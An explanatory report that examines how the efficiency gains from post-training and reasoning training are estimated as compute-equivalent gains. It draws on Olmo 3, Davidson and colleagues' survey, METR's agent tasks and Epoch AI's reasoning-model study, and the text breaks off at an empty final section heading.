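# Estimating how much post-training contributes to AI software progress when its compute is undisclosed

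## What does it mean to say that post-training makes AI training more efficient?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are trained in several stages. Pre-training, the first stage and usually the largest, teaches a model to predict text from a very large dataset. In post-training, which follows, developers show the model examples of good answers, then let it attempt tasks and adjust it towards the attempts that score well. All of this takes compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips carry out.

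Each year, developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Some of this reduction comes from better pre-training and some from better post-training. Forecasters need to know how much each contributes to judge whether the trend will last.

### How developers build a model

Few developers publish a full training recipe, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a family of models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets).

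During pre-training, that model processed about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, academic papers and code. At each point the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. The pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions.

Mid-training continues in the same way on a smaller, better dataset. For Olmo 3, this was 100 billion tokens, heavy on maths, code and question answering, and the team mixed in instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. Further training on long documents then produces the base model. The term "mid-training" is new and loosely defined. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives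 its own working definition because there is no standard one. The definition affects how gains are attributed. Ettinger and colleagues count mid-training as part of building the base model, so any reasoning skill the model learns from those worked examples counts as a pre-training gain, though it would have counted as post-training if the team had used the same examples one stage later.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the base model to predict the answers, which teaches it to follow instructions. The datasets are much smaller than those used in pre-training. For example, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an SFT mix of 939,104 prompts.

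The next stage trains the model on human preferences. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) summarises how this worked for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People compared several responses to the same prompt, and a separate "reward model" learned to predict their ratings. The language model was then trained with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces attempts and training pushes it towards those that score highly. The reward model supplied the scores. Many developers, including Olmo 3's, now use a simpler method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers and needs no reward model.

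Many current models then go through RL with checkable rewards. The developer supplies problems whose answers a program can verify, such as maths exercises or coding tasks with tests. The model writes attempts, the program marks them, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Reasoning training is post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, and it mostly uses this kind of RL. Olmo 3 Think is one model trained this way.

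The order of the stages varies. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the developers of Apertus 1.5, another open model, ran RL before DPO and added a final alignment stage. One version of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to RL. But each stage starts from the parameters that the previous stage produced. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which retrains a small OLMo 2 model, SFT starts from the end of mid-training, DPO starts from the finished SFT model, and two rounds of RL follow. The gain from a stage therefore depends on its starting point, and may be smaller or larger from a different one.

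Every answer a model gives uses inference compute, and longer reasoning uses more. Developers take this into account when they train the model. About 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of training compute, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), but recent production systems train on hundreds or thousands, because a small model trained for a long time takes less compute to run than a large one trained for a short time. Olmo 3 32B was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter. The compute that went into a model can therefore be well above the minimum its capability required, which is a problem because the field measures progress by that minimum.

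### Software progress, effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

A newsletter post published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. Imagine a graph with training compute along the bottom and capability up the side. With fixed software, more compute buys more capability, so the line rises. Better software moves the whole line to the left. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain, and it gives the definition of effective compute:

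effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

For example, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* how much effective compute grew between 2012 and 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match a well-known image classifier fell by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5 million-fold increase in effective compute. They call the calculation speculative, and it uses a single image task to represent all of AI.

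For a single innovation, Davidson and colleagues use the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Take a model trained with compute C and measure its performance without the innovation. Measure it again with the innovation. Then estimate the compute C′ that an unimproved model would have needed to do as well:

CEG = C′ / C

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40% on an exam, and 55% after a new kind of fine-tuning. If pre-training alone would have taken 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 55%, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 5. The CEG therefore expresses a post-training improvement as a multiple of pre-training compute.

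The conversion depends on how much capability extra compute buys. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale and model capability as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the return to compute and b stands for the quality of the software. An innovation that raises b by some amount Δb, and leaves k alone, cuts the compute needed by a factor of exp(Δb / k). Their average k, from three generations of Meta's Llama models, is 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 points. A post-training method that adds 0.39 points at fixed compute is then worth a factor of 10. But k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three generations, and the same 0.39 points would be worth about 25 at one end of that range and 7 at the other.

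The factor can also vary with the task and the amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues point out that teaching a model to use a calculator helps with arithmetic and little else, whereas more pre-training helps with nearly everything, so a CEG of 5 on one benchmark does not mean a fivefold gain overall. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and Lynch, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. According to the Epoch AI post, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. The gain from a scale-dependent innovation like this is not very informative unless the scale is also given.

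Better data counts as software progress because the definition depends only on how much compute a capability takes. If a developer filters out junk and the model learns as much from half the tokens, training takes half the FLOP, as if someone had invented a better algorithm. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo, comes close to Qwen 3 32B, an Alibaba model of the same size, after training on about one-sixth as many tokens. At equal size, that means roughly one-sixth of the compute. The two models score close to each other on most of the tests, but on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Olmo scores 57.5 and Qwen 67.3. The comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from data and how much from algorithms. The Epoch AI post suggests that data explains most software progress in general, and avoids the older phrase "algorithmic progress"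 for that reason.

However, some data takes uncounted compute to produce. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model, called the teacher. The Epoch AI post cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The usual way of counting makes this a 33-fold saving because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

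### A factor, a rate and an input

Talk of "gains from post-training" can refer to three quantities that have different units.

A one-off efficiency gain is a single multiplier. For example, reasoning training might improve performance on some benchmark as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would. The yearly rate of software progress is a multiplier per year that combines everything that changed in that year. Published estimates are mostly several-fold, with very wide error bars. Growth in post-training compute is an increase in the amount of compute developers used, not a gain in efficiency.

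Olmo 3 shows how easily extra post-training compute can be mistaken for better efficiency. After the first release, the team continued its best RL run with the same recipe for another 21 days on 224 chips, which produced a better model, Olmo 3.1 Think. Someone who knew only the pre-training compute would see the same figure for both models and attribute the improvement to better software.

A 10-fold efficiency gain can be converted to a yearly rate only if we know how long it took. Hernandez and Brown list a 10-fold gain in image classification that took four years, or about 1.8-fold per year, and a 9-fold gain in machine translation that took one year.

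Estimating a yearly rate requires knowing how gains combine as well as when they arrived. Suppose two innovations, each worth a factor of 10 when tested alone, arrive over two years. If they multiply, the total is 100 and the rate is 10 times a year. If the newer one adds only a factor of 2 once the older is in place, the total is 20 and the rate is about 4.5. If it replaces the older one, the total is 10 and the rate is about 3.2. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined gains fall well short of the product, though they found too few studies to settle it. They tabulate the case of AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. Its developers added six techniques one after another to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six additions lowered the score slightly. Some techniques are also hard to improve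 on once found. Davidson and colleagues give the example of taking a majority vote among many answers, which may be a "one time" gain that raises the rate only in the year it arrives.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up progress is the rate of decline in the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability. It is comparatively easy to observe. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019, developers could match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with 44 times less compute.

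A series like that starts only once the capability exists. The 44-fold saving is measured from AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved over scaling up the methods of 2011. Hernandez and Brown think these missing savings are probably the larger part of progress. They suggest that scaling up an older game-playing system to the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could easily have taken a thousand times more compute.

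Progress at the frontier is how much better software improves the most capable models for a given amount of compute. Measuring it requires estimating, for example, how good a model trained with 2020 methods and 2024 compute would have been. Nobody trained that model, so researchers extrapolate. The short essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* adds that scaling old methods up to match new ones may give a different efficiency factor from scaling new methods down to match old ones, and that people often confuse the two.

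Post-training can help weaker models catch up without improving the best ones. Microsoft's Orca, a small model, learned from detailed answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Davidson and colleagues put its gain at about 10. They also note that this method requires a better model to learn from, so it can't improve the best model in the world. A rate of progress measured across many models trained this way will be faster than the rate at which the best models improve.

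### Two meanings of "post-training efficiency"

The phrase can mean that post-training lets a developer reach the same final capability with less pre-training, which is what a CEG measures. It can also mean that the developer gets the same result from RL with less RL compute. Ettinger and colleagues report a fourfold speed-up in RL training, which is close to the second kind of gain but may not be exactly that, because they measured speed, and keeping chips busier saves time and money without necessarily saving any FLOP.

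The two kinds of saving can differ greatly in size, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a model takes 100 units of compute for pre-training and 10 for RL. If a better RL method lets a base model trained with half the compute reach the same final score, the total falls from 110 to 60, a factor of 1.8. If a method instead halves the RL compute, the total falls only to 105, a factor of 1.05. But if RL also takes 100 units, halving it reduces the total from 200 to 150, a factor of 1.3. The value of reducing RL compute therefore depends on RL's share of the total, which is not public for most leading models.

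### What outsiders can see

A model's benchmark scores and release date are public, and outsiders can sometimes estimate its pre-training compute using a rule of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) also use in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. For Olmo 3 32B this gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Post-training has no similar rule, because the compute in an RL run depends on how many attempts the model writes for each problem and how long they are, and developers may repeat a stage several times before they keep a result. Companies rarely publish any of this. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring only pre-training, and the Epoch AI post finds too little public data to work out a trend in post-training compute. When a new model beats an old one of similar pre-training compute, outsiders therefore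 can't tell from public figures whether its developer found better methods or used more compute in post-training.

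## How is the gain from a single post-training innovation converted into compute?

A single innovation is easier to measure than a whole new model, because the paper that introduces it usually compares models with and without it. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues used such comparisons in the founding survey of the subject. They took fourteen "post-training enhancements" from other people's papers and worked out a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for most of them, without running any experiments. Since then, the evaluation organisation METR has measured post-training gains directly on agent tasks, a team working with SaferAI has tried to add the survey's gains up into a yearly rate, and other researchers have applied the same conversion to reasoning models.

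The survey's category is broader than post-training. It also includes prompts and programs built around a model, which involve no training because they don't change the model's parameters.

### Reading compute off a benchmark score

Of the two quantities in the CEG, C′ / C, the hard one to find is C′, the compute an unimproved model would need to match the improved score, because usually nobody has trained that larger model. Davidson and colleagues get round this in two ways. If a paper reports several model sizes, they look for a small model with the innovation that beats a larger one without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the CEG, since even the larger amount wasn't enough to catch up. If there is no such pair, they assume, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If a tenfold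 increase in compute adds s points, an innovation that adds Δ points has

CEG = 10^(Δ / s)

When several pairs of models qualify, the survey keeps the one with the highest ratio. This is reasonable if the gain is the same at every scale, but otherwise the estimate reflects the scale at which the gain was largest.

### Four worked cases

The first method works well for a technique called verification. A version of GPT-3 with about 6 billion parameters generates 100 solutions to a maths word problem, and a second copy of the model, fine-tuned to judge whether a solution is correct, picks the best. This beats a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that was fine-tuned on the same problems but answers only once. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the CEG is above 26. Training the verifier took 7,500 problems × 100 solutions × 200 tokens, or 150 million tokens, which is 0.05%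 of the 300 billion used to pre-train GPT-3. But verification makes each answer take about 200 times as much inference compute.

A later improvement to verification requires the second method. The original verifier learned only from whether a solution's final answer was right. The new one learned from human labels on each step of the reasoning, and the score rose by about 8 points. With the old kind of verifier, a model with roughly 200 times the pre-training compute had scored 20 points higher (72% against 52%), so 8 points are worth 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the pre-training compute. The baseline already had a verifier, so this is only the gain from improving it. The change took very little compute, but people had to label 800,000 steps. At five seconds each, that is more than a thousand hours of work, which the CEG leaves out.

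Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beats GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates with about one-twentieth of the training compute (1.5 × 10²² FLOP against 3.1 × 10²³), so its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on those tasks is above 20. On general question answering, the largest model it beats used only 7 times its compute. It gains nothing on translation, even though one of its tools is a translator. Toolformer and GPT-3 also come from different model families, so differences in data or design may explain some of the 20-fold gain.

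The final case is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains examples of step-by-step reasoning for the model to imitate. On two sets of maths problems, this improved Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than scaling it up to 540 billion parameters did, which gives a CEG of about 9. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models from Anthropic and got between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks. On an eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave no meaningful estimate. They give two reasons for the lower estimates. The largest PaLM was trained on too little data for its size, so its extra compute improved it less than it should have, which inflated the first estimate. The second set of benchmarks also contained less maths.

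### The estimates by class

The table gives the survey's main estimates. The fine-tuning column shows compute as a share of pre-training compute, and the inference column shows how many times more compute each answer takes.

| Class | Innovation | CEG | Fine-tuning | Inference | Changes the model's parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | >20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 | Yes |
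| Tools | WebGPT, which uses a web browser | >13 on question answering | 0.01% | 1 | Yes |
| Tools | Looking up similar text | >43 on one dataset, less on others | <3.3% | <1.1 | Yes |
| Prompting | A few solved examples | >26 on one benchmark, less on others | 0 | 5 to 50 | No |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | >9 on many benchmarks | 0 | 10 | No |
| Scaffolding | LATS, a search agent | >10 on coding | 0 | 80 | No |
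| Choosing among answers | Verification | >26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 | Only a separate verifier's |
| Choosing among answers | Verifier trained on each step | 8 on maths | 0.001% | 1 | Only a separate verifier's |
| Choosing among answers | AlphaCode's six techniques | 6 on coding | 0.45% | <2 | Yes, for most of the six |
| Fine-tuning and data | Minerva, trained on cleaned science papers | 5 on science, >67 on maths | 10% | 1 | Yes |
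| Fine-tuning and data | Orca, trained on a larger model's answers | 10 | 2.5% | 1 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and data | Coding puzzles the model wrote itself | >22 on coding | 0.04% | 1 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and data | InstructGPT | >3,900 on human preference, >130 on some benchmarks, none on many | 0.31% | 1 | Yes |

Most of the gains exceed a factor of 5, and some exceed 20. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, except for Minerva, Orca and text lookup. Davidson and colleagues had too little data to give any figure for some scaffolding (programs that break a task into steps and call the model repeatedly).

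The last column matters because some of these techniques are not clearly post-training. Prompting and scaffolding don't train anything. Verification trains a second model and leaves the first unchanged. Minerva continues training PaLM on 118 gigabytes of scientific text, which many developers would now call mid-training. The text-lookup method also trains on pre-training data. The clear cases of post-training are Toolformer, WebGPT, Orca, the coding puzzles, InstructGPT and most of AlphaCode's techniques. Their gains on the benchmarks that suited them are about 6 or higher, so the survey's broad finding holds for them too.

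### InstructGPT: people preferred a model a hundred times smaller

InstructGPT has by far the largest figure in the table. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, many of them with answers written by contractors, and then applied RL using the contractors' rankings of its outputs. On new prompts, contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a few examples in its prompt, so prompting alone closed part of the gap.

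From these results, Davidson and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning was worth more than a 30-fold increase in model size and RL more than a further 130-fold, and they multiply the two to get a CEG of 3,900. The largest GPT-3 in the comparison is only about 130 times the size of the smallest, so no pair of models shows a 3,900-fold gain directly. The product is right only if the two gains multiply fully, which they doubt elsewhere in the survey. In a footnote to the same estimate, they multiply 4 by 130 instead and get 520.

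Measuring which outputs people prefer is also different from measuring capability. RL trained InstructGPT to produce what the contractors liked, and the contractors then judged it. Davidson and colleagues say the measure therefore overstates the gain. Ouyang and colleagues found that RL lowered scores on public benchmarks for reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and French-to-English translation. Mixing some pre-training text back into the RL stage recovered much of the loss, but not all. One result looks more like a gain in capability. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

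The survey's second figure for InstructGPT, a CEG above 130 on some benchmarks, may not be meaningful for one of them, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. According to the survey, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on this benchmark. But Ouyang and colleagues report that the same InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size. Unless the two papers used different measures, both can be true only if the small GPT-3 beat the large one. Extra compute would then lower the score, so it would make no sense to ask how much extra compute GPT-3 needs to match InstructGPT.

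The compute figures also disagree. Training the large GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is the work of a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a day). Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for the final RL model, or 0.13% and 1.6% of that total. Davidson and colleagues counted training tokens and got 0.14% and 0.17%, which is nearly right for supervised fine-tuning but about ten times too low for RL. Counting training tokens leaves out the compute that RL uses to write and score responses, and in this case it also left out the extra pre-training text. InstructGPT therefore used more than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and outsiders who estimate RL compute from a dataset's size can be wrong by a factor of ten even when the developer has published that size.

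### METR's test on agent tasks

METR (2024) had access to the base model of GPT-4, which outsiders rarely see, so it could test the model before and after post-training. It assembled 195 tasks that a model had to carry out by running commands on a computer, such as writing small programs, repairing a faulty server and answering hard questions. With the same simple scaffolding, the base model solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points), and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% (±6 points).

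METR compares this with the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, which was about as large when both models ran in METR's most elaborate agent, but it does not give a CEG. Davidson and colleagues cite outside estimates that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so one could put the post-training gain at roughly 10. That conversion is shaky because OpenAI hasn't published either compute figure and the two models probably differ in more than compute. Both had also been through post-training, whereas a CEG depends on how a larger base model would have scored without any. A base model that fails 95% of agent tasks because it doesn't act like an agent might still fail most of them with ten times the compute.

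METR also lists reasons why its figures may be too high. It kept some groups of tasks only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo could solve some of the tasks in the group. The researchers also spent only a day or two finding a good prompt for the base model, which needs a good prompt more than the finished model does.

The team then tried to improve the finished model. They gave it better prompts and more tools, and had it write eight possible actions at each step so that a reward model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, could choose one. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but the gain is not statistically significant. METR reads this as some evidence that it isn't easy to improve a model much once a developer has fine-tuned it well for agent tasks. However, METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, and it expected that a lot of room for improvement remained. A contributor to *We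 are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that this room has shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because developers now use RL to draw out much more of what a model can do.

### Why a high CEG can mean little

A CEG divides what the innovation adds by what compute adds, so it can be large because compute adds very little. In the formula above, the CEG goes to infinity as s goes to zero. For example, Davidson and colleagues fitted lines to PaLM's scores and got a CEG for Minerva's fine-tuning of 5 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 1,700 on MATH, a much harder set. Adding majority voting raised the MATH figure to 1.2 million. They call some of these numbers implausibly high and suspect that the scores don't follow a straight line.

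Small errors in the slope also cause large errors in the CEG. The survey gives LATS a second CEG of about 400 on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. This comes from a lead of 39 points and a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. The slope is based on just two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the true slope were 20, the CEG would be about 90. If it were 10, the CEG would be about 8,000.

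The published cases are not a fair sample. Researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their method does well, and Davidson and colleagues add that researchers are more likely to include a larger model for comparison when it makes the method look good. The survey often could not compute a CEG without that larger model, so the bias affects both which innovations get into the table and the size of their gains. The choice of baseline also affects the CEG. The CEG of 22 for self-written coding puzzles compares a model fine-tuned on code with one that wasn't, and any sensible coding dataset would have closed part of that gap.

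All this makes the single figures unreliable and mostly too high. I trust the survey's weaker claim, that fine-tuning that takes little compute can improve performance as much as using several times the pre-training compute, on tasks similar to those it trains.

### Do gains multiply?

Suppose a model scores 40% on a benchmark where each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points. Fine-tuning on worked solutions raises the score to 54%. Gaining those 14 points from compute alone would take 10^(14/20), or about 5, times as much compute, so fine-tuning has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 5. A round of RL, applied to the original model instead, also raises the score to 54%, so it has the same CEG. If the gains multiplied, using both would give a CEG of about 25 and a score of 68%.

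But suppose that 8 of each method's 14 points come from the same questions, because both methods correct the same arithmetic errors. Together they add 14 + 14 − 8 = 20 points, which brings the score to 60% and the combined CEG to 10. Whichever method comes second adds a factor of 2, though a paper that tested it alone would correctly report a CEG of 5.

There is little data on how the gains from separate innovations combine. METR's small gain on top of OpenAI's post-training fits the pattern of overlap. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a write-up by Lifland, Becker and Campos for the AI risk assessment organization SaferAI, reports one apparent exception. It involves LATS and ReAct, a simpler method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. On HotpotQA, they estimated that ReAct alone was equivalent to multiplying compute by 4, LATS alone by 400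 and the two together by about 1,850, slightly more than the product of 1,600. They had expected LATS to replace ReAct rather than add to it. However, these estimates use the same two-model slope as before. Davidson and colleagues also describe the 39-point lead behind the 400 as a lead over ReAct, so the two teams disagree about the baseline.

### Stacking gains into a yearly rate

Lifland and colleagues wanted to know how much more capable a leaked or openly released model would become as people found new ways to enhance it. They arranged the survey's innovations by date, added others, and tried to work out the total gain available at each point in time.

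They first adjusted each CEG to an imagined average task. InstructGPT's 3,900 became 30, and chain of thought became 3, a compromise between the survey's two estimates. They then gave each innovation a "composability" between 0 and 1, which says how much of its gain survives when a larger one is already in place:

combined gain = larger gain × (smaller gain)^composability

At a composability of 1, the two gains multiply fully, and at 0 the smaller one adds nothing. In the invented example above, composability is about 0.43. Lifland and colleagues used a gain of 26 for solved examples in the prompt and 3 for chain of thought, with a composability of 0.5. The combined gain is therefore 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45, rather than the 78 that full multiplication would give.

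To combine the five classes they sorted the class totals from largest to smallest, C₀ to C₄, and discounted each more heavily than the one before:

total = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

With M = 0.6, the total grew by about one order of magnitude (OOM) a year, which is a factor of 10. M is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. They also tried 0.3, 0.45 and 0.8, which they considered defensible, and got 0.6, 0.8 and 1.6 OOMs a year, or factors of about 4, 6 and 40. The totals vary even more. From their final figures for the five classes (169, 161, 45, 44 and 16), the formula gives about 1,200 with M = 0.3, about 45,000 with M = 0.6 and 2.4 million with M = 0.8. Multiplying the five figures together gives 860 million.

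The table behind the estimate also has at least one unexplained step. The total for fine-tuning and data jumps from 30 to 134 at an innovation with a composability of 0, which should have left the total unchanged. Lifland and colleagues call the whole document preliminary, say it involves a lot of guesswork, and ask readers not to take the yearly figure too seriously.

Even if this figure were sound, it would not be the rate at which post-training improves. Many of the innovations it covers are prompts and scaffolding, and some use over a hundred times more inference compute than a plain answer, so part of the growth comes from using more inference compute. Lifland and colleagues think this raises their estimate, though they expect the innovations they missed to roughly cancel it out. The figure also describes the growth from accumulating innovations on one base model, which can't continue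 forever. Lifland and colleagues point out that no amount of enhancement would get GPT-2 to write competition code as well as GPT-4.

They propose experiments in which researchers apply different combinations of innovations to a fixed set of base models and run the same benchmarks each time. Testing every combination of two innovations takes only four runs per model (neither, each alone, and both), but ten innovations would take 1,024, so in practice researchers would have to choose which combinations to test. These experiments would measure composability directly, and Lifland and colleagues suggest that they might also let researchers drop the CEG and track scores instead. Davidson and colleagues call for similar experiments, with models trained compute-optimally and benchmarks chosen in advance to prevent cherry-picking. The SaferAI write-up is presented as context for upcoming experiments,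 but no results from them appear to have been published.

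## How large was the gain from reasoning models, and how much of it came from training?

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024, after Davidson and colleagues had published their survey. The model did far better on maths and science tests than GPT-4o, which it probably started from. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Their study, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, puts this compute-equivalent gain (CEG) at a factor of around 10 on three benchmarks, with a very wide margin of error. They think reasoning training most likely added less than 20% to the models' training compute.

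Reasoning training changes a model's parameters, but a reasoning model also writes much longer answers than its predecessor, so each answer takes more inference compute. The factor of 10 combines both effects, and researchers disagree about how much of it to attribute to each.

### From a score to a multiple of compute

Ho and Berg plot benchmark score against pre-training compute for one developer's models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They fit the points with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat close to 0% and 100% and steep in between. Then they choose a reasoning model and the non-reasoning model it presumably started from. They find the pre-training compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divide it by the non-reasoning model's training compute.

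Davidson and colleagues used a straight line for the same purpose, which predicts scores above 100% if compute rises far enough. A sigmoid avoids this. It becomes a straight line if one converts each score p, written as a fraction, to its logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the logit rises by s for every tenfold increase in compute, and the non-reasoning model lies on the curve, then

CEG = 10^((logit of new score − logit of old score) / s)

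In an invented example, reasoning training raises a score from 27% to 73%, which moves its logit from about −1 to +1, a gap of 2. If the curve relating logits to compute has a slope of 2 per order of magnitude, closing that gap takes 10 times as much compute, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 10. A flatter curve through the same starting point, with a slope of 1.5, gives 10^(2/1.5), or about 21.5. As with LATS in Davidson and colleagues' survey, the estimate depends heavily on the slope, which comes from a handful of older models.

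High scores are also hard to convert to a CEG. At a slope of 2, a rise from 73% to 95% gives a CEG of about 9, nearly the same as a rise from 27% to 73%, which is more than twice as many points. If the model's true score is 97% rather than 95%, the CEG is about 17, so a two-point error that would hardly matter in the middle of the scale nearly doubles the estimate.

### What the model pairs showed

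Ho and Berg estimate that going from GPT-4o to o1-high (o1 with its reasoning effort set to high) was equivalent to using about 9 times the pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. This is the only exact figure they give. They repeated the calculation on MATH level 5, which contains high-school competition problems, and on OTIS Mock AIME, which contains mock papers for an American maths competition. They also compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, o1-medium and o3-high. The gains across the three benchmarks were on the order of 10 times, though they had no Mock AIME score for o1-high. The comparison with o3 is the most speculative, since OpenAI may have built o3 on the later GPT-4.1.

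Their other pair comes from Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer directly or use "extended thinking", in which it first reasons at length, up to a token budget the user sets. Ho and Berg assume it is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added, because Anthropic described 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of 3.5 Sonnet. The resulting CEGs range from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

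The gain varied with the benchmark even within one pair. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, 3.7 Sonnet's CEG was four times higher on Mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond. The GPT models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude models gained more on MATH. The figure of 10 is therefore a rough middle of scattered results and is unlikely to hold on another benchmark.

Ho and Berg think the gain from reasoning models was plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer or from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token. They limit this claim to these benchmarks. The ranking also depends on the amount of compute, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

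Ho and Berg averaged the scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark for which Epoch AI had both. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, or a CEG of about 1. On most of the others, the reasoning models led by more than 5 percentage points. The benchmarks with little or no gain included GeoBench, in which the model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction.

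They suggest that reasoning training helps most where a program can check the answer, as in maths, because checking provides a clear training signal. But reasoning models also did better on VPCT, which involves images, and on AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open-ended questions. On AidanBench, several of them beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI probably trained with more compute.

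### Why the estimate is fragile

Ho and Berg had to guess which models to pair. If Anthropic also gave 3.7 Sonnet newer data or more pre-training, the CEG counts those improvements as part of the gain from reasoning. GPT-4o and 3.5 Sonnet had already been through ordinary post-training, so the study measures what reasoning training and longer answers added to that, not how much post-training as a whole adds to a base model.

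The evidence also comes from only two developers. Ho and Berg had too few models to fit a curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, no clear reasoning model in Meta's Llama family, and no compute estimates for Google's Gemini. Even with more data, a DeepSeek comparison would be hard to interpret, because DeepSeek partly distilled its non-reasoning model, V3, from an earlier version of its reasoning model, R1. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit that comparing it with R1 is supposed to measure. Some models' training data may also have included test questions.

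Newer models in the GPT series had better pre-training data and algorithms as well as more compute, but the fitted curve attributes all the improvement to compute. This makes the slope too steep. In the invented example, if better methods account for 0.5 of the slope of 2, the slope for compute alone is 1.5, and the CEG is 21 instead of 10. Ho and Berg point out that their method may underestimate the gain for this reason.

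The method could also err in the other direction. It divides by the compute that went into the non-reasoning model, so it gives the wrong answer if that model doesn't lie on the curve. Suppose the curve predicts a score of 27% for that model, but it is unusually good for its compute and scores 40%. The method still gives a CEG of 10 for a reasoning model that scores 73%, although the rise from 40% to 73% corresponds to a CEG of only about 5. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the lead that the non-reasoning model already had.

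Finally, most benchmarks use closed questions with checkable answers, which reasoning models handle best. Ho and Berg acknowledge this selection bias but still call their results fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks. That seems right to me for maths and science questions, but I would not use 10 as the gain for AI work in general.

### Dividing the gain between training and longer answers

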